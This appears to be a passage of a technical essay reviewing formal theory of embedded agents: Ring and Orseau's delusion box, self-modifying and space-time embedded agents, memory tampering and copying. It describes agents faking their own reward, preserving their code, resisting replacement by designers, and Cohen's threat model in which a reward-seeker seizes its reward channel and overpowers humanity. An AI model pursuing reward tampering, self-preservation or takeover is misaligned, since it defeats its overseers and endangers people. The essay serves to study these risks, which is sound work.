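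The simpleton's reward need not be zero for the reward-seeker to behave like the survival agent. Suppose the simpleton leaves the box alone and collects some fixed honest reward *s* below 1. The reward-seeker then gets 1 while its code is intact and *s* otherwise. This is the survival agent's utility, rescaled and shifted, so it ranks plans in the same order as long as they all cover the same number of steps. For such plans, the equivalence can fail only if *s* depends on where the simpleton ends up. For example, suppose one place has a 10% risk of an immediate overwrite, after which the simpleton would earn 0.9 per step, and another has a 5% risk, after which it would earn 0.1. The expected reward per step is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 in the first place and 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.955 in the second. The reward-seeker therefore picks the riskier place, while the survival agent picks the safer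 one.

If **true information** could not get through beside the faked reward, the agent would have to choose between a perfect score and a view of approaching threats. Say that an agent that keeps its eyes open has a 0.5% chance per step of losing its code, and a blind one has a 2% chance. Over 100 steps, the first can expect to stay intact for about 79 steps and the second for about 43. Faking the reward for 43 steps beats earning an honest reward for 79 steps whenever the honest reward averages less than 0.55. A reward-seeker in a poor environment would thus blind itself and accept a much shorter life. (An agent that knew every future event in advance would lose nothing by going blind, but that requires a deterministic world.)

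The agent must also **know its environment already**. Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to assume that a learning reward-seeker will, in the limit, behave like one that does. This is hard to reconcile with Statement 5, since a learner that stops exploring may never reach that limit. Before it finds the box, a reward-seeker will take risks to get reward. It prefers a task that gives 0.9 per step with a 10% risk of an immediate overwrite to a safe task that gives 0.5, because the risky task's expected reward is 0.81 per step. A learner can also be destroyed without taking any risk that it knows of. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots itself in the head while trying to dry its hair.

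A reward-seeker with a horizon of 5 steps will enter a place where an overwrite is certain after 20. Its horizon moves with it, so it takes the overwrite into account only about 15 steps later, when it may be too late to leave. It behaves like a survival agent with the same horizon, which also does little to avoid later overwrites. The argument also contains a small slip. Ring and Orseau define survival by the program returned at the end of a step, *c*<sub>*t*</sub>, but Statement 6 uses the program that chose the action, *c*<sub>*t*−1</sub>. A reward-seeker collects its last reward before it matters what replaces it, so it plans for survival one step less far ahead than the survival agent does. This hardly matters with a horizon of 100 steps, but with a horizon of one step the reward-seeker ignores what happens to its code.

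Ring and Orseau's setup also assumes that an agent can use the box without penalty, because the inner environment has no access to the box's program and so can't punish cheating. Suppose instead that the environment overwrites any agent whose reward it finds to be doctored. Over ten steps, faking the reward earns 1 on the first step and nothing afterwards, while honest behaviour earns ten times the average honest reward. If that average is below 0.1, the reward-seeker fakes the reward and accepts the overwrite, but the survival agent never does.

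### Agents that must blind themselves

The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker can't use the box without replacing the observations that would warn them of danger, so their case is less clear-cut. Ring and Orseau see two likely outcomes for the goal-seeker. It may first look for a safe state in the inner environment, which it could reach by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating with its environment, and then use the box there for as long as it needs. Or it may pursue the goal without the box, though if doing so is dangerous, it may prefer the box after all.

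The goal-seeker needs to keep its code only until it reaches its goal. It can reach the goal only once, and after that every future is worth 0 to it, with or without its code, so unlike the reward-seeker it has no reason to go on protecting itself. The robot whose goal was a finished wall could reach that goal with three faked observations, so it needs to keep its code for only three steps.

For the prediction-seeker, the paper again allows only two programs, but the simpleton now passes the inner environment's output through the box unchanged. An overwrite would therefore expose the agent to the full complexity of the world and cause a long run of wrong predictions. The informed prediction-seeker avoids this and behaves much like a survival agent. The learning one faces what Ring and Orseau call a "cruel dilemma". It must learn about its environment to live longer, but learning means making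 prediction errors, and looking around may itself be dangerous. The trade-off between 79 steps and 43 applies here too, with the share of correct predictions in place of the honest reward, so a prediction-seeker that gets fewer than 55% of its honest predictions right does better blind. Ring and Orseau expect the learning agent to find the box quite appealing.

### The knowledge-seeker

The delusion box is useless to the knowledge-seeking agent, so it gives the agent no endless supply of utility to protect. The agent must still preserve its code, because it would become a simpleton that learns nothing if its code were overwritten. But according to Statement 7, it can't be reduced to a survival agent.

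Ring and Orseau argue this using a related agent, which gets a utility of 1 whenever an observation differs from its prediction. If an overwritten agent receives only predictable zeros, then every surprise shows that the code is intact. But intact code doesn't guarantee a surprise, so the surprise and survival utility functions differ. The substitution is a little awkward, since a surprise-seeking agent would get utility from watching television static. But the conclusion also follows directly for the knowledge-seeker, because an agent that spends its life in an empty room can get full survival utility while learning nothing.

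The two agents accept different risks. The knowledge-seeker tries to minimise the weight of the environments it hasn't ruled out. Suppose that staying somewhere safe would reduce that weight to 1/8 by the time that counts, and that an expedition would reduce it to 1/1,000. For simplicity, suppose also that an overwrite on the way would leave the weight where it is now. With a risk *r* of an overwrite, the expedition leaves an average weight of *r* + (1 − *r*)/1,000. This is below 1/8 if *r* is below about 12%, so the knowledge-seeker would accept a risk up to that level. If it had nothing left to learn in the safe place, it would leave at almost any risk. The survival agent would refuse any avoidable risk. Ring and Orseau write that the threat of death makes the knowledge-seeker "somewhat more timorous", which seems about right.

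They argue for basing general AI on a knowledge-seeker because it is the only one of the four agents that behaves as designed. Later theory gives them some support. Orseau pointed out to Muehlhauser that such an agent doesn't face the usual conflict between exploring and exploiting what it knows, because its exploration *is* exploitation. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), the later agent that ignores noise shares the original one's asymptotic optimality in deterministic computable environments. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the two have the same value function in deterministic worlds.

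These theorems, however, concern agents whose code nothing can change, and mortality causes problems even for them. When the probabilities an agent assigns to its possible next observations add up to less than 1, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the probability of its own death. The 2015 paper describes two deterministic environments with such a shortfall, where only one action would reveal which of the two the agent is in. A knowledge-seeking agent that doesn't first rescale the probabilities to add up to 1 may not choose that action.

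The bigger objection is that the comparison tests only for self-deception, and an agent that doesn't deceive itself can still be harmful. Ring and Orseau consider it an advantage that the knowledge-seeking agent is interested in every part of its environment, but the agent doesn't care what happens to those parts. If cutting off a city's electricity were the quickest way to rule out hypotheses, the agent would do it. It would also have a reason to stop its designers from replacing it with a more useful agent that learned less. The paper therefore makes a good case that knowledge is hard to fake, but a much weaker case for building an agent that seeks only knowledge.

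### Guarding the reward

Ring and Orseau don't discuss who would want to overwrite a reward-seeker. The obvious candidates are its operators, once they notice that it has stopped doing its job. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne explored this conflict between agent and operators in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). An earlier paper in the same line of work, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, cited Ring and Orseau for AIXI's "eventual degeneration into reward hijacking".

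Cohen explained the argument in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. It starts with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to a reward-seeking agent. The agent's experience fits two hypotheses equally well. Under what Cohen calls the distal model, the reward is the number on the box, and under the proximal model, it is the number the camera reads. The agent can test this by holding paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model.

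The argument needs four assumptions to get this far:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a human would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It doesn't consider the proximal model vastly less plausible than the distal one from the start.
4. Experiments are cheap compared with what the agent stands to gain.

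A rough calculation shows how the last three work together. Suppose the honest reward averages 0.9 and a test gives up one full step of reward. If the agent counts the next 1,000 steps and gives the proximal model a probability of one half, then control of the camera is worth 0.5 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 50 steps of full reward, far more than the test gives up. If it counts only five steps and gives the proximal model one chance in a billion, the test isn't worth making. Cohen thinks the third assumption fails for a chess program, because "I get reward when I win" is a far simpler hypothesis than one involving a planet, a computer and a way to tamper with it. He expects it to hold for agents that already need detailed models of computers and cameras for their work.

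Two more assumptions lead to disaster: a rich enough set of actions probably makes it possible to take over the world, and a sufficiently advanced agent is likely to beat a weaker one in a game that it can win. Once the agent controls its reward, its only remaining task is to keep that control. Cohen's agent would take whatever actions raised the probability of maximal reward for the next million years from 1 − 10<sup>−6</sup> to 1 − 10<sup>−7</sup>, for instance by building defences against comets. Its objective gives it no reason to save energy. People also need energy, for example to grow food, and the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes the result as a competition that people would lose. Cohen and Hutter wrote in The Decoder that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival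 of humanity".

This argument doesn't need several of the conditions in Statement 6. It involves no simpleton, and the agent learns what it needs to know about its environment by experiment rather than knowing the environment in advance. But the argument does need strong assumptions about the agent's ability. Cohen accepts that a weaker agent would do better not to interfere, because it would be switched off if it tried.

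The horizon matters as much as it did for Ring and Orseau. Cohen agrees that an agent that cares only about the next hour of reward would probably be safe if it cannot tamper with the clock that ends the hour, since it is hard to take over the world in an hour. One of his proposals is to seal the agent in an enclosure with a human operator and have it care only about rewards that arrive before the operator leaves, so it gains nothing from later events outside. Another is a pessimistic agent, which judges each course of action by the worst outcome among the models it still finds plausible and therefore avoids doing anything radically new. Both proposals deliberately break one of his assumptions.

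Simpler remedies are less effective. One interviewer suggested putting paper in front of the camera a few times during training and signalling to the agent that this isn't the real reward. Cohen answered that if the signal were, say, a button press, the proximal model could incorporate it by becoming "the number the camera sees, unless someone presses the button". The interviewers also asked whether several equally capable agents might restrain one another. Cohen expects such agents to cooperate with each other, but not with people, to secure all their rewards.

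The deepest objection is Alex Turner's, in the post *Reward is not the optimization target*. In training, reward is the signal that selects and adjusts the program, and the resulting program need not want reward, just as people shaped by natural selection mostly don't want to maximise their number of descendants. In an interview with Hear This Idea, Cohen replied that evolution is slow and can test a policy only in real life, while a training algorithm can also try out imagined situations. Evolution has had no time to adapt people to sperm banks, but an algorithm with a decent model of the world could anticipate them. His main reply is that an agent constantly facing new tasks has to learn what counts as success while it is running. It must therefore treat some observation as evidence about its goal, and any observation has a physical source that the agent could tamper with.

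That reply shows that tampering is possible, but not that the agent would value the result. A player can use the scoreboard to learn the rules of an unfamiliar game without wanting to alter it. Everitt and Hutter's restricted agent, which learns its utility function from rewards but may not take actions that would bias the evidence, is a formal example, though it covers only a single action. Cohen doesn't claim that such agents are impossible. He has designed an exception to his second assumption himself, but he thinks that ordinary progress in reinforcement learning won't produce one without a special effort. His conclusion is therefore most convincing for agents that planners build to maximise a reward signal over a long period, and less so for agents merely trained with one.

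Cohen's agent is also less attached to its own code than the survival agent is. An interviewer asked why it wouldn't just edit the memory cell that holds its reward. Cohen answered that this wouldn't be enough, because someone could still shut the computer down the next day, so the agent would also have to secure the computer. It would not have to do this work itself, though. If a more advanced agent offered to run a helper program that would guarantee maximal reward to everyone involved, Cohen sees no reason for it to refuse.

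## Space embedding and space-time embedding: the 2012 definition

The fully modifiable agent of 2011 still had a perfect memory of its history and an infinitely fast computer to run its code, both outside the world. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring move them inside. They begin with an agent that has limited computing power, as Russell's does, and finish with an equation that contains no actions, observations or separate agent.

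### An agent that writes its successor

The definition starts by combining Legg's sum over environments with Russell's bounded optimality. The agent runs on a machine that allows *T* steps of computation per interaction and *L* bits of storage, which must hold both the program and all the data it retains. At step *t* the current policy *π*<sub>*t*</sub> receives only the latest observation. It outputs an action *a*<sub>*t*</sub> and a complete new policy *π*<sub>*t*+1</sub>, which takes over at the next step. If the policy runs out of time or space, the machine fills in default values.

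An agent of this kind can remember something only by writing it into its successor, so any learning it does is self-modification. In the earlier example with two levers, *π*<sub>1</sub> might pull lever B and name a successor that reads the reward. The successor pulls B if the reward was 1 and A if it was 0, and it turns into a program that always pulls that same lever.

The value of such an agent, after a history *h* of actions and observations, is

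$$V(\pi_t,h)=\sum_{a_t,\,\pi_{t+1}}\pi_t(a_t,\pi_{t+1}\mid o_{t-1})\sum_{o_t}\rho(o_t\mid ha_t)\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(ha_to_t)+V(\pi_{t+1},ha_to_t)\big]$$

Policies may choose both the action and the successor at random, so the first sum averages over the pairs that *π*<sub>*t*</sub> might produce. The rest works like the earlier recursion, with *γ*<sub>*t*</sub> as the weight of step *t* and the successor making the next decision.

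The horizon function now has one index instead of two. Earlier it was *w*(*t*, *k*), because the agent decided afresh at every step *t* how much step *k* should count. Now someone scores the agent's whole run once, at the start, so each step needs only one fixed weight, and the weights add up to 1. For the same reason, there is no maximum inside the recursion. The only maximum is over the choice of the first policy. The optimal agent *π*\* is the *π*<sub>1</sub> with the highest value among all policies within the limits *T* and *L*.

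Orseau and Ring suggest thinking of *ρ* as a universal prior that people have biased with everything relevant they know about the world. No algorithm can then calculate the values exactly, but the program with the highest value is still an ordinary program that fits in *L* bits.

### Space embedding: the agent proposes

So far the environment can't read or alter the policy. The next version puts the agent's code and memory into the environment, where the environment can do both. The agent's output is now a pair, an ordinary action and a *proposed* next policy, and the environment's answer is also a pair, an ordinary observation and the *actual* next policy:

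$$a_t=\langle a'_t,\pi'_{t+1}\rangle,\qquad o_t=\langle o'_t,\pi_{t+1}\rangle$$

The recursion looks almost the same as before, except that *π*<sub>*t*+1</sub> now comes from the environment's answer:

$$V(\pi_t,h)=\sum_{a_t}\pi_t(a_t\mid o'_{t-1})\sum_{o_t}\rho(o_t\mid ha_t)\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(ha_to_t)+V(\pi_{t+1},ha_to_t)\big]$$

The fully modifiable agent of 2011 already faced this risk to its code. In the 2012 definition, the environment can also change the agent's memory, because whatever the agent remembers is part of *π*<sub>*t*+1</sub>. The history *h* in the equation is still accurate, but it is the evaluator's record, and the agent may remember something quite different.

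The infinitely fast outside computer still runs the code, so Orseau and Ring set the limits *T* and *L* aside for the moment. They also notice that the division into actions and observations no longer does any work. An environment that can write to the agent's storage can put an observation there directly, and an agent can leave its action there for the environment to find. One can read every output as a new state of the same storage. The environment leaves *π*<sub>*t*</sub> in it, the outside computer runs *π*<sub>*t*</sub> and leaves the result *π*′<sub>*t*</sub>, and the environment turns that into *π*<sub>*t*+1</sub>:

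$$V(\pi_t,h)=\sum_{\pi'_t}\pi_t(\pi'_t)\sum_{\pi_{t+1}}\rho(\pi_{t+1}\mid h\pi_t\pi'_t)\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(h\pi_t\pi'_t\pi_{t+1})+V(\pi_{t+1},h\pi_t\pi'_t)\big]$$

Here *h* is the sequence of earlier storage states. A space-embedded agent can in principle predict that its operators will give it new sensors or faster code, since the operators are part of the environment. AIXI can't represent such an event.

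### No agent is best everywhere

Orseau and Ring point out that no reward-seeking agent is asymptotically as good as every other agent in all environments, because an environment that reads code can reward one program and not another. They give this reason in one sentence, which can be expanded into a short proof.

No program is as good in the long run as every other agent in all environments. For any program *π*, we can build an environment *q* that holds a copy of *π* and compares it with the agent's program at the first step. If the two match, *q* gives a reward of 0 at every step, and otherwise it gives 1 at every step. In *q*, the average reward is therefore 0 for *π* and 1 for any other program after any number of steps, so *π* does worse in the long run.

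The environment has to store the result of its first comparison. If it compared the code again at every step, *π* could avoid a match by changing one character of its own code that doesn't affect its behavior.

The reason for this conclusion is newer than the conclusion itself. The ordinary framework allows a world in which action 0 on the first step leads to a reward of 0 forever and action 1 to a reward of 1 forever, as well as a world in which these rewards are swapped. Whatever an agent does first, some other agent does permanently better in one of the two. Hutter had already noted in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that for some classes of environments no policy can approach the best possible average reward in every member. He also proved that a policy can do so for ergodic Markov decision processes, in which, roughly, no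 mistake is permanent. Restricting environments to ergodic ones doesn't help when they read the agent's code, because nothing that *π* does in *q* makes any difference.

Theorists of the ordinary framework usually settle for a weaker standard, asymptotic optimality. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) shows that some uncomputable agents meet one version of it in all deterministic computable environments, for certain horizon functions, and that no computable agent can. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an agent that meets a stricter version if its horizon is bounded. The standard requires only that the agent eventually act optimally "from its position", in the words of *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020). An agent that falls into a trap still meets the standard, because nothing else it could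 do from there would be better. *π* also meets it in *q*, since no action could earn it anything. Orseau and Ring's result therefore rules out an agent that matches all its rivals, but not one that meets the weaker standard.

An environment that punishes one particular program also doesn't rule out the existence of *π*\*, which needs only the best average score. Such an environment must contain a copy of the program it punishes. If the program's shortest description has 1,000 bits, a universal prior gives the environment a weight of roughly 2<sup>−1000</sup>, and the environment can lower the program's score by no more than that. Environments with simpler rules, such as punishing every program longer than a certain size, would carry much more weight.

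Decision theorists have argued about whether such cases should count against an agent. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) treats as unfair any problem that punishes agents for the decision procedure they use, because no theory is safe from such problems. It counts a problem as fair if it responds only to what an agent does or would do. Even fair problems can be hard for ordinary learning methods. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues that agents that learn by estimating the value of each action may fail to settle on the best policy when rewards depend directly on the agent's policy. Excluding *q* makes sense when the question is which decision theory to use, but a designer whose program will run on a computer that other people can inspect has less reason to exclude it.

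### When the environment can write to memory

The companion paper, *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, studies writable memory by itself. The memory is a list of past actions and observations, and the list may be false.

Orseau and Ring's first theorem shows that an agent with unlimited computing power can detect some forged memories. If it chooses its actions deterministically, it can compute what it would have done at each point of its recorded history, and any recorded action that differs must be forged. Their second theorem shows that this helps little. An environment can behave normally for ten steps, delete the last five entries from the history, change the last remaining observation, and repeat. The agent did choose every action still on record, so it detects nothing wrong. After 1,000 steps, the environment has tampered with the memory about 100 times, and the agent remembers about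 500 steps.

A reliable clock would expose this trick, because the memory is too short. For agents that have such a clock, the paper offers three statements supported by arguments instead of proofs:

- The prediction-seeking agent can be the victim of endless undetected changes. After enough time in a world that always shows 0, its behaviour becomes computable, and the same goes for a world that always shows 1. An environment can therefore work out both histories and alternate between them. At one step the agent remembers a lifetime of zeros and at the next a lifetime of ones, and each memory agrees with its own policy.
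- The reward-seeking agent is open to the same trick in environments where it has stopped exploring.
- The knowledge-seeking agent can miss only finitely many changes, because no computable environment can keep predicting its actions. Orseau and Ring admit a gap here: they haven't excluded an environment that turns a true history into a false one by some mechanical swap of symbols.

The knowledge-seeker has this protection because it is uncomputable and its environments are computable. An agent computed by a computable world lacks this advantage, because that world could in principle run a copy of the agent's program ahead of time.

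The third theorem concerns random behaviour. Consider an environment that gives the agent the same memory *o*<sub>0</sub>, with reward 0, after each of the first two steps. It notes the action the agent takes at step 2. From then on, whenever the agent repeats that action, the environment returns *o*<sub>0</sub> and a reward of 0 again, and any other action earns a reward of 1. A deterministic agent always does the same thing when it has the same memory, so it repeats its action forever and never earns anything. An agent that picks uniformly among *n* actions avoids the noted one with probability 1 − 1/*n*, so it earns 0.5 per step with two actions and 0.9 with ten. (The paper gives the average as 1/*n*, which is right only for two actions. The theorem holds either way.)

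In the ordinary framework AIXI loses nothing by being deterministic. Here the deterministic agent fails because every step looks like the one before. A pseudorandom number generator would not help if its state were stored in the same memory, but a clock that the environment couldn't reset would, because the agent could then act differently at different times. Hibbard compares the result with matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ, so a predictable player loses. In his simulations of repeated play, two agents learned each other's habits with lookup tables that grew when they won and shrank when they lost. Over a wide range of settings one agent ended up with all the resources, but more frequent random choices made the contest stable.

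Orseau and Ring doubt that encryption works as a defence in general, since some environments give the agent no way to write to its own memory. Hibbard proposes a small secure memory that the environment can neither read nor change. The agent would keep secret keys there and use them to check the rest of its memory for tampering. It would then protect the secure memory as a means to its other goals. The proposal is sensible engineering, but it restores a little of the dualism that the 2012 papers were meant to remove.

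An agent that knows its memory may be false faces a harder problem, since it doesn't even know how many steps it has lived through. It needs a probability for each world that could have put it in its present memory state *m*. For an agent that only observes, the paper proposes

$$\rho^*(m)=\sum_q w_q\,\frac{1}{\Gamma}\sum_{t\,:\,q\text{ outputs }m\text{ at step }t}\gamma_t$$

where *w*<sub>*q*</sub> is the prior weight of the environment *q* and Γ is the sum of all the step weights *γ*<sub>*t*</sub>. If the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, a world that produces *m* only at step 1 contributes half its prior weight, and one that produces *m* only at step 10 contributes less than a thousandth. The agent therefore leans towards worlds in which it is young. Orseau and Ring accept this bias because equal weights on infinitely many steps would have no finite sum.

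For an agent that acts, the calculation is circular. To judge an action, the agent must predict what it will do with its next memory, which requires considering every past that could have led to that memory, including its own earlier choices. The paper avoids this circularity by giving equal weight to all action sequences of the same length, whatever policy might have produced them. Its closing discussion acknowledges that there may be no perfect way to assign these probabilities, and suggests that altering an advanced agent's memory might be a particularly effective way to change its behaviour.

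### Space-time embedding: the environment computes

A space-embedded agent has a better computer than its world could ever supply. The last step takes that computer away. In the equation for the storage states, *π*<sub>*t*</sub>(*π*′<sub>*t*</sub>) was the probability that the outside computer, running *π*<sub>*t*</sub>, leaves *π*′<sub>*t*</sub> behind. Orseau and Ring replace it with a probability *ρ*′(*π*′<sub>*t*</sub> | *hπ*<sub>*t*</sub>) that the environment, by its own workings, turns one into the other. The environment now makes both moves in every cycle, so they merge into one, and what remains is a sequence of states *π*<sub>1</sub>, *π*<sub>2</sub>, *π*<sub>3</sub> and so on:

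$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{L}}V(\pi_1),\qquad V(\pi_{1:t})=\sum_{\pi_{t+1}\in\Pi}\rho(\pi_{t+1}\mid\pi_{1:t})\,\big[\gamma_{t+1}\,u(\pi_{1:t+1})+V(\pi_{1:t+1})\big]$$

Here *π*<sub>1:*t*</sub> is the sequence of states up to step *t*, Π is the set of all possible states, and Π<sup>*L*</sup> is the set of states no longer than *L* bits. The value of a sequence is the average, over all possible next states, of that step's weighted utility plus the value of the sequence extended by that state.

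Suppose programmers are choosing between two programs. Program A spends all its computing time on its task and has a utility of 1 at every step while its code is intact, but each step carries a 20% risk that something corrupts it, after which its utility is 0. Program B spends part of its time checking and repairing itself, which lowers its utility to 0.7 and its risk to 5%. If the next three steps count equally, A is slightly better, with an expected total of 1.95 against 1.90. Over ten steps, B is much better, with 5.34 against 3.57. Neither program makes a decision in this calculation. Speed, reliability and self-repair all enter through *ρ*, which describes how likely each state is to follow another.

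The time limit *T* is no longer necessary, because the environment determines how much computing the agent gets. The agent can affect its hardware, so a program's value includes any benefit from a faster or sturdier machine that it leads to.

The length limit remains, but it applies only to *π*<sub>1</sub>. Without it there might be no best program. Suppose that each extra bit lets the programmers prepare for one more contingency and halves the remaining gap to a perfect score. A program of *n* bits then scores 1 − 2<sup>−*n*</sup>, so a longer program always scores higher. A limit of *L* bits leaves finitely many programs, at least one of which must have the highest score. In practice *L* is the number of bits the programmers are prepared to write. After the first step the environment determines the agent's size, and the agent may grow if it finds more storage. Hibbard notes that a finite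 environment wouldn't need the limit.

### The tape and the heart

In the first of Orseau and Ring's two pictures of this arrangement, the environment is a Turing machine with several tapes, one of which holds the agent. This single machine replaces the two in Hutter's picture of AIXI and uses the agent's tape like any other working memory. Adding more agents only requires adding more tapes.

The second picture uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step a live cell stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a dead cell turns on if exactly three are. A working computer can be built under these rules. The agent starts as a square of cells that the programmers fill in as they like, and the cells outside may be in any state. Orseau and Ring call the pattern in some critical part of the square the agent's "heart". Utility is 1 at every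 step while the heart keeps its pattern and 0 otherwise. The heart is in danger from gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid and can destroy what they hit.

Suppose *L* is 10,000 bits, so the square is 100 by 100 cells, and the heart is a two-by-two block at its centre, which is stable when nothing touches it. Each cell depends only on its neighbours, so influence travels at most one cell per step. Nothing outside the square can therefore reach the heart in the first 49 steps. A glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so one starting at the corner of the square takes nearly 200 steps to reach the heart. If the horizon function counts only the first 49 steps, a bare block in an otherwise empty square gets a perfect score.

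With a longer horizon, the other 9,996 cells matter. Small Life patterns called eaters absorb a glider that arrives along the right path and then recover. A ring of eaters would protect the heart only against gliders on those paths. If threats may come from any direction, a better program might detect a glider in time to block it or move the heart out of the way. As Orseau and Ring say, the agent may have to learn about its surroundings and respond intelligently, provided that *L* is large enough. Such a program would be very hard to build, because most complicated machines in Life break when a single stray cell hits them.

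More of this agent may change than of the 2011 survival agent, whose whole code had to stay the same. Everything except the heart may change, and the heart itself may drift across the grid if the utility function follows it. The utility function also doesn't need to concern the agent. The later states *π*<sub>2</sub>, *π*<sub>3</sub> and so on can cover the entire grid, with only *π*<sub>1</sub> limited to *L* bits, so the programmers could try to maximize the number of live cells anywhere on the grid. The best starting pattern for that purpose might well destroy itself early on.

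### Who makes the choice

The definition maximizes only over *π*<sub>1</sub>. Orseau described the problem to Muehlhauser as finding, given a realistic environment and a block of memory on some computer in it, the initial setting of the bits that gives the best expected future. Only the programmers therefore make a genuine choice, and they make it before the program starts. What the program does afterwards follows from its bits and the workings of the world. The utility function also belongs to the programmers, and the best program need not contain any representation of it.

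This arrangement lets Orseau and Ring avoid a problem of self-reference. An embedded agent changes the world merely by computing, so an agent that wants to predict the consequences of its actions would have to predict the consequences of making that prediction. The agent doesn't have to solve this problem, because the definition assigns every program a value that includes the effects of its computing, then picks the program with the highest value. That program may or may not reason about itself, depending on whether doing so raises its value.

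Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, gives an example of how this helps, though he uses it to criticize Legg's measure. In his Heating Up game, a box holds ten prizes and should release only one to each agent. An agent can take its one prize, or it can crack the box open with a very long calculation and take all ten. A thermometer destroys the prizes if the agent's computer gets too hot. Legg's measure can't represent this problem, because the outcome depends on how the agent computes and not only on what it does. Under Orseau and Ring's definition, a program that takes one prize scores 1, a program that cracks the box at full speed scores 0, and one that works slowly, with pauses to cool down, scores 10 if it has time to finish. The slow program gets this score even if it has no concept of heat and its programmers came up with the pauses.

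Self-reference remains a problem, though, because someone still has to evaluate the candidate agents. Orseau and Ring acknowledge that the programmers live in the same world, so the agent is ultimately a product of that world's initial conditions. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) adds that a self-improving AI choosing its own next version is in exactly the programmers' position. It can treat future versions as an ordinary part of the environment and compare a radical redesign with leaving itself alone. But then it must reason about programs at least as powerful as itself, and the paper's agents, which act only on proofs, run into problems of self-reference as a result.

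The definition does allow some questions that the older framework didn't. AIXI exists from the first step, whereas an embedded agent must come from somewhere, so one can ask which worlds would most probably have produced a given set of intelligent bits. One can also ask which part of the whole computation is the agent, and what it means for that agent to die. Orseau and Ring raise these questions but don't answer them.

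### Whether the definition assumes too little

They also concede that "we greatly lack insight into *ρ*". Hibbard calls the framework elegant and sees its few assumptions as a strength, because it can express any way of embedding an agent. But he thinks it can't serve as the basis of a solution, since it offers no way to calculate *ρ*. Soares accepts that the definition characterises the problem people face when they build an embedded agent. But he objects that the builders must supply *ρ* from the start, so the definition offers little insight into how an agent could learn about the world that computes it.

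In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) agree that the model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they are "not convinced that it is a useful theory of intelligence" because it assumes so little. Hutter's opinion carries some weight, since the definition derives from his own agent.

Orseau had answered similar worries in 2013. He told Muehlhauser that some people thought the framework too general because it loses the essence of agency, which is dealing with inputs and outputs. He replied that it can describe even stones, which ignore their inputs and always output the same thing, but that the real world is like this too. He added that an AI that copied itself and spread across many machines would be hard to identify as a single agent in any framework. His answer to those who found the framework too difficult to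 work with was "don't blame the framework, blame the real world". He and Ring had wanted a definition closer to reality, even if theorems about it were harder to prove.

This is a good reply to the complaint about difficulty, but it doesn't answer Wyeth and Hutter's objection. For any program *π* of at most *L* bits, a utility function that is 1 for every sequence beginning with *π* and 0 for every other makes *π* optimal, whatever *ρ* is. So unless someone specifies the utility function, the definition rules out no program and predicts no behaviour. The same construction would work on AIXI's recursion if its utility function were left unspecified, but Hutter fixes both the utility and the prior, and his theorems depend on that. Fixing the prior is harder here. Soares points out that almost no computable environment contains a given program, and that nobody has a satisfactory account of what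 containing one means.

The stone is also a problem for the claim that the equation defines *intelligence*. In the Game of Life example with a short horizon, the inert block gets a perfect score, so no clever machine can do better. The value measures how well a starting pattern serves some purpose in some world. Intelligence raises this value only when the purpose and the world require it, whereas Legg's measure at least averages over every world in its class.

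The definition is hard to fault as a statement of the problem that programmers face, and Orseau mostly defends it as that. Results about embedded agents have come from adding assumptions to this definition or a similar one. For example, in *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) assume a world that can run any program and in which every part follows the same local rule, as in the Game of Life. They note that earlier work on embedded versions of AIXI, including Orseau and Ring's, didn't consider how an agent learns with limited capacity. With these two assumptions and their own objective, they prove that an agent's capacity limits its performance, however large the agent is.

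## Copying an agent or moving it to another machine: Orseau's multi-slot model

The 2012 definition left open which part of a computation is the agent. This becomes a practical question when someone copies a software agent to a second computer. Orseau returned to it in two papers at the 2014 conference on artificial general intelligence. *The Multi-Slot Framework* defines a model in which the environment can copy and delete agents. *Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents* uses the model to work out when an ideal reward-seeker would agree to move.

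In the slides for his talk *The Multi-Slot Framework: Teleporting Intelligent Agents* (2014), Orseau proposes testing whether an event such as teleportation preserves an agent's identity by offering a rational agent a reward for an action that causes the event. If the agent refuses, he concludes that the event does not preserve its identity, because the agent that would collect the reward is not the one that has to act.

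### Slots and copies

In the ordinary framework an agent has one history, and the value of an action is an average over the possible next observations. This works because exactly one of them will occur. But if the environment copies the agent and shows 0 to one copy and 1 to the other, both observations follow the same history with certainty, so their probabilities add up to 2. Assigning one half to each would make the probabilities add up to 1, but that is a decision about how the agent should regard its copies, and nothing in the framework justifies it.

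Orseau therefore puts each agent in a numbered slot, which one can picture as a computer or a robot body. A slot is either empty or holds one agent's program and memory. Each time step has three stages:

1. Every agent outputs an action and a new version of its memory.
2. The environment copies memories between slots. Staying put counts as a copy from a slot to itself, so an agent disappears from its slot if the environment leaves out that copy.
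3. The environment sends an observation to every occupied slot.

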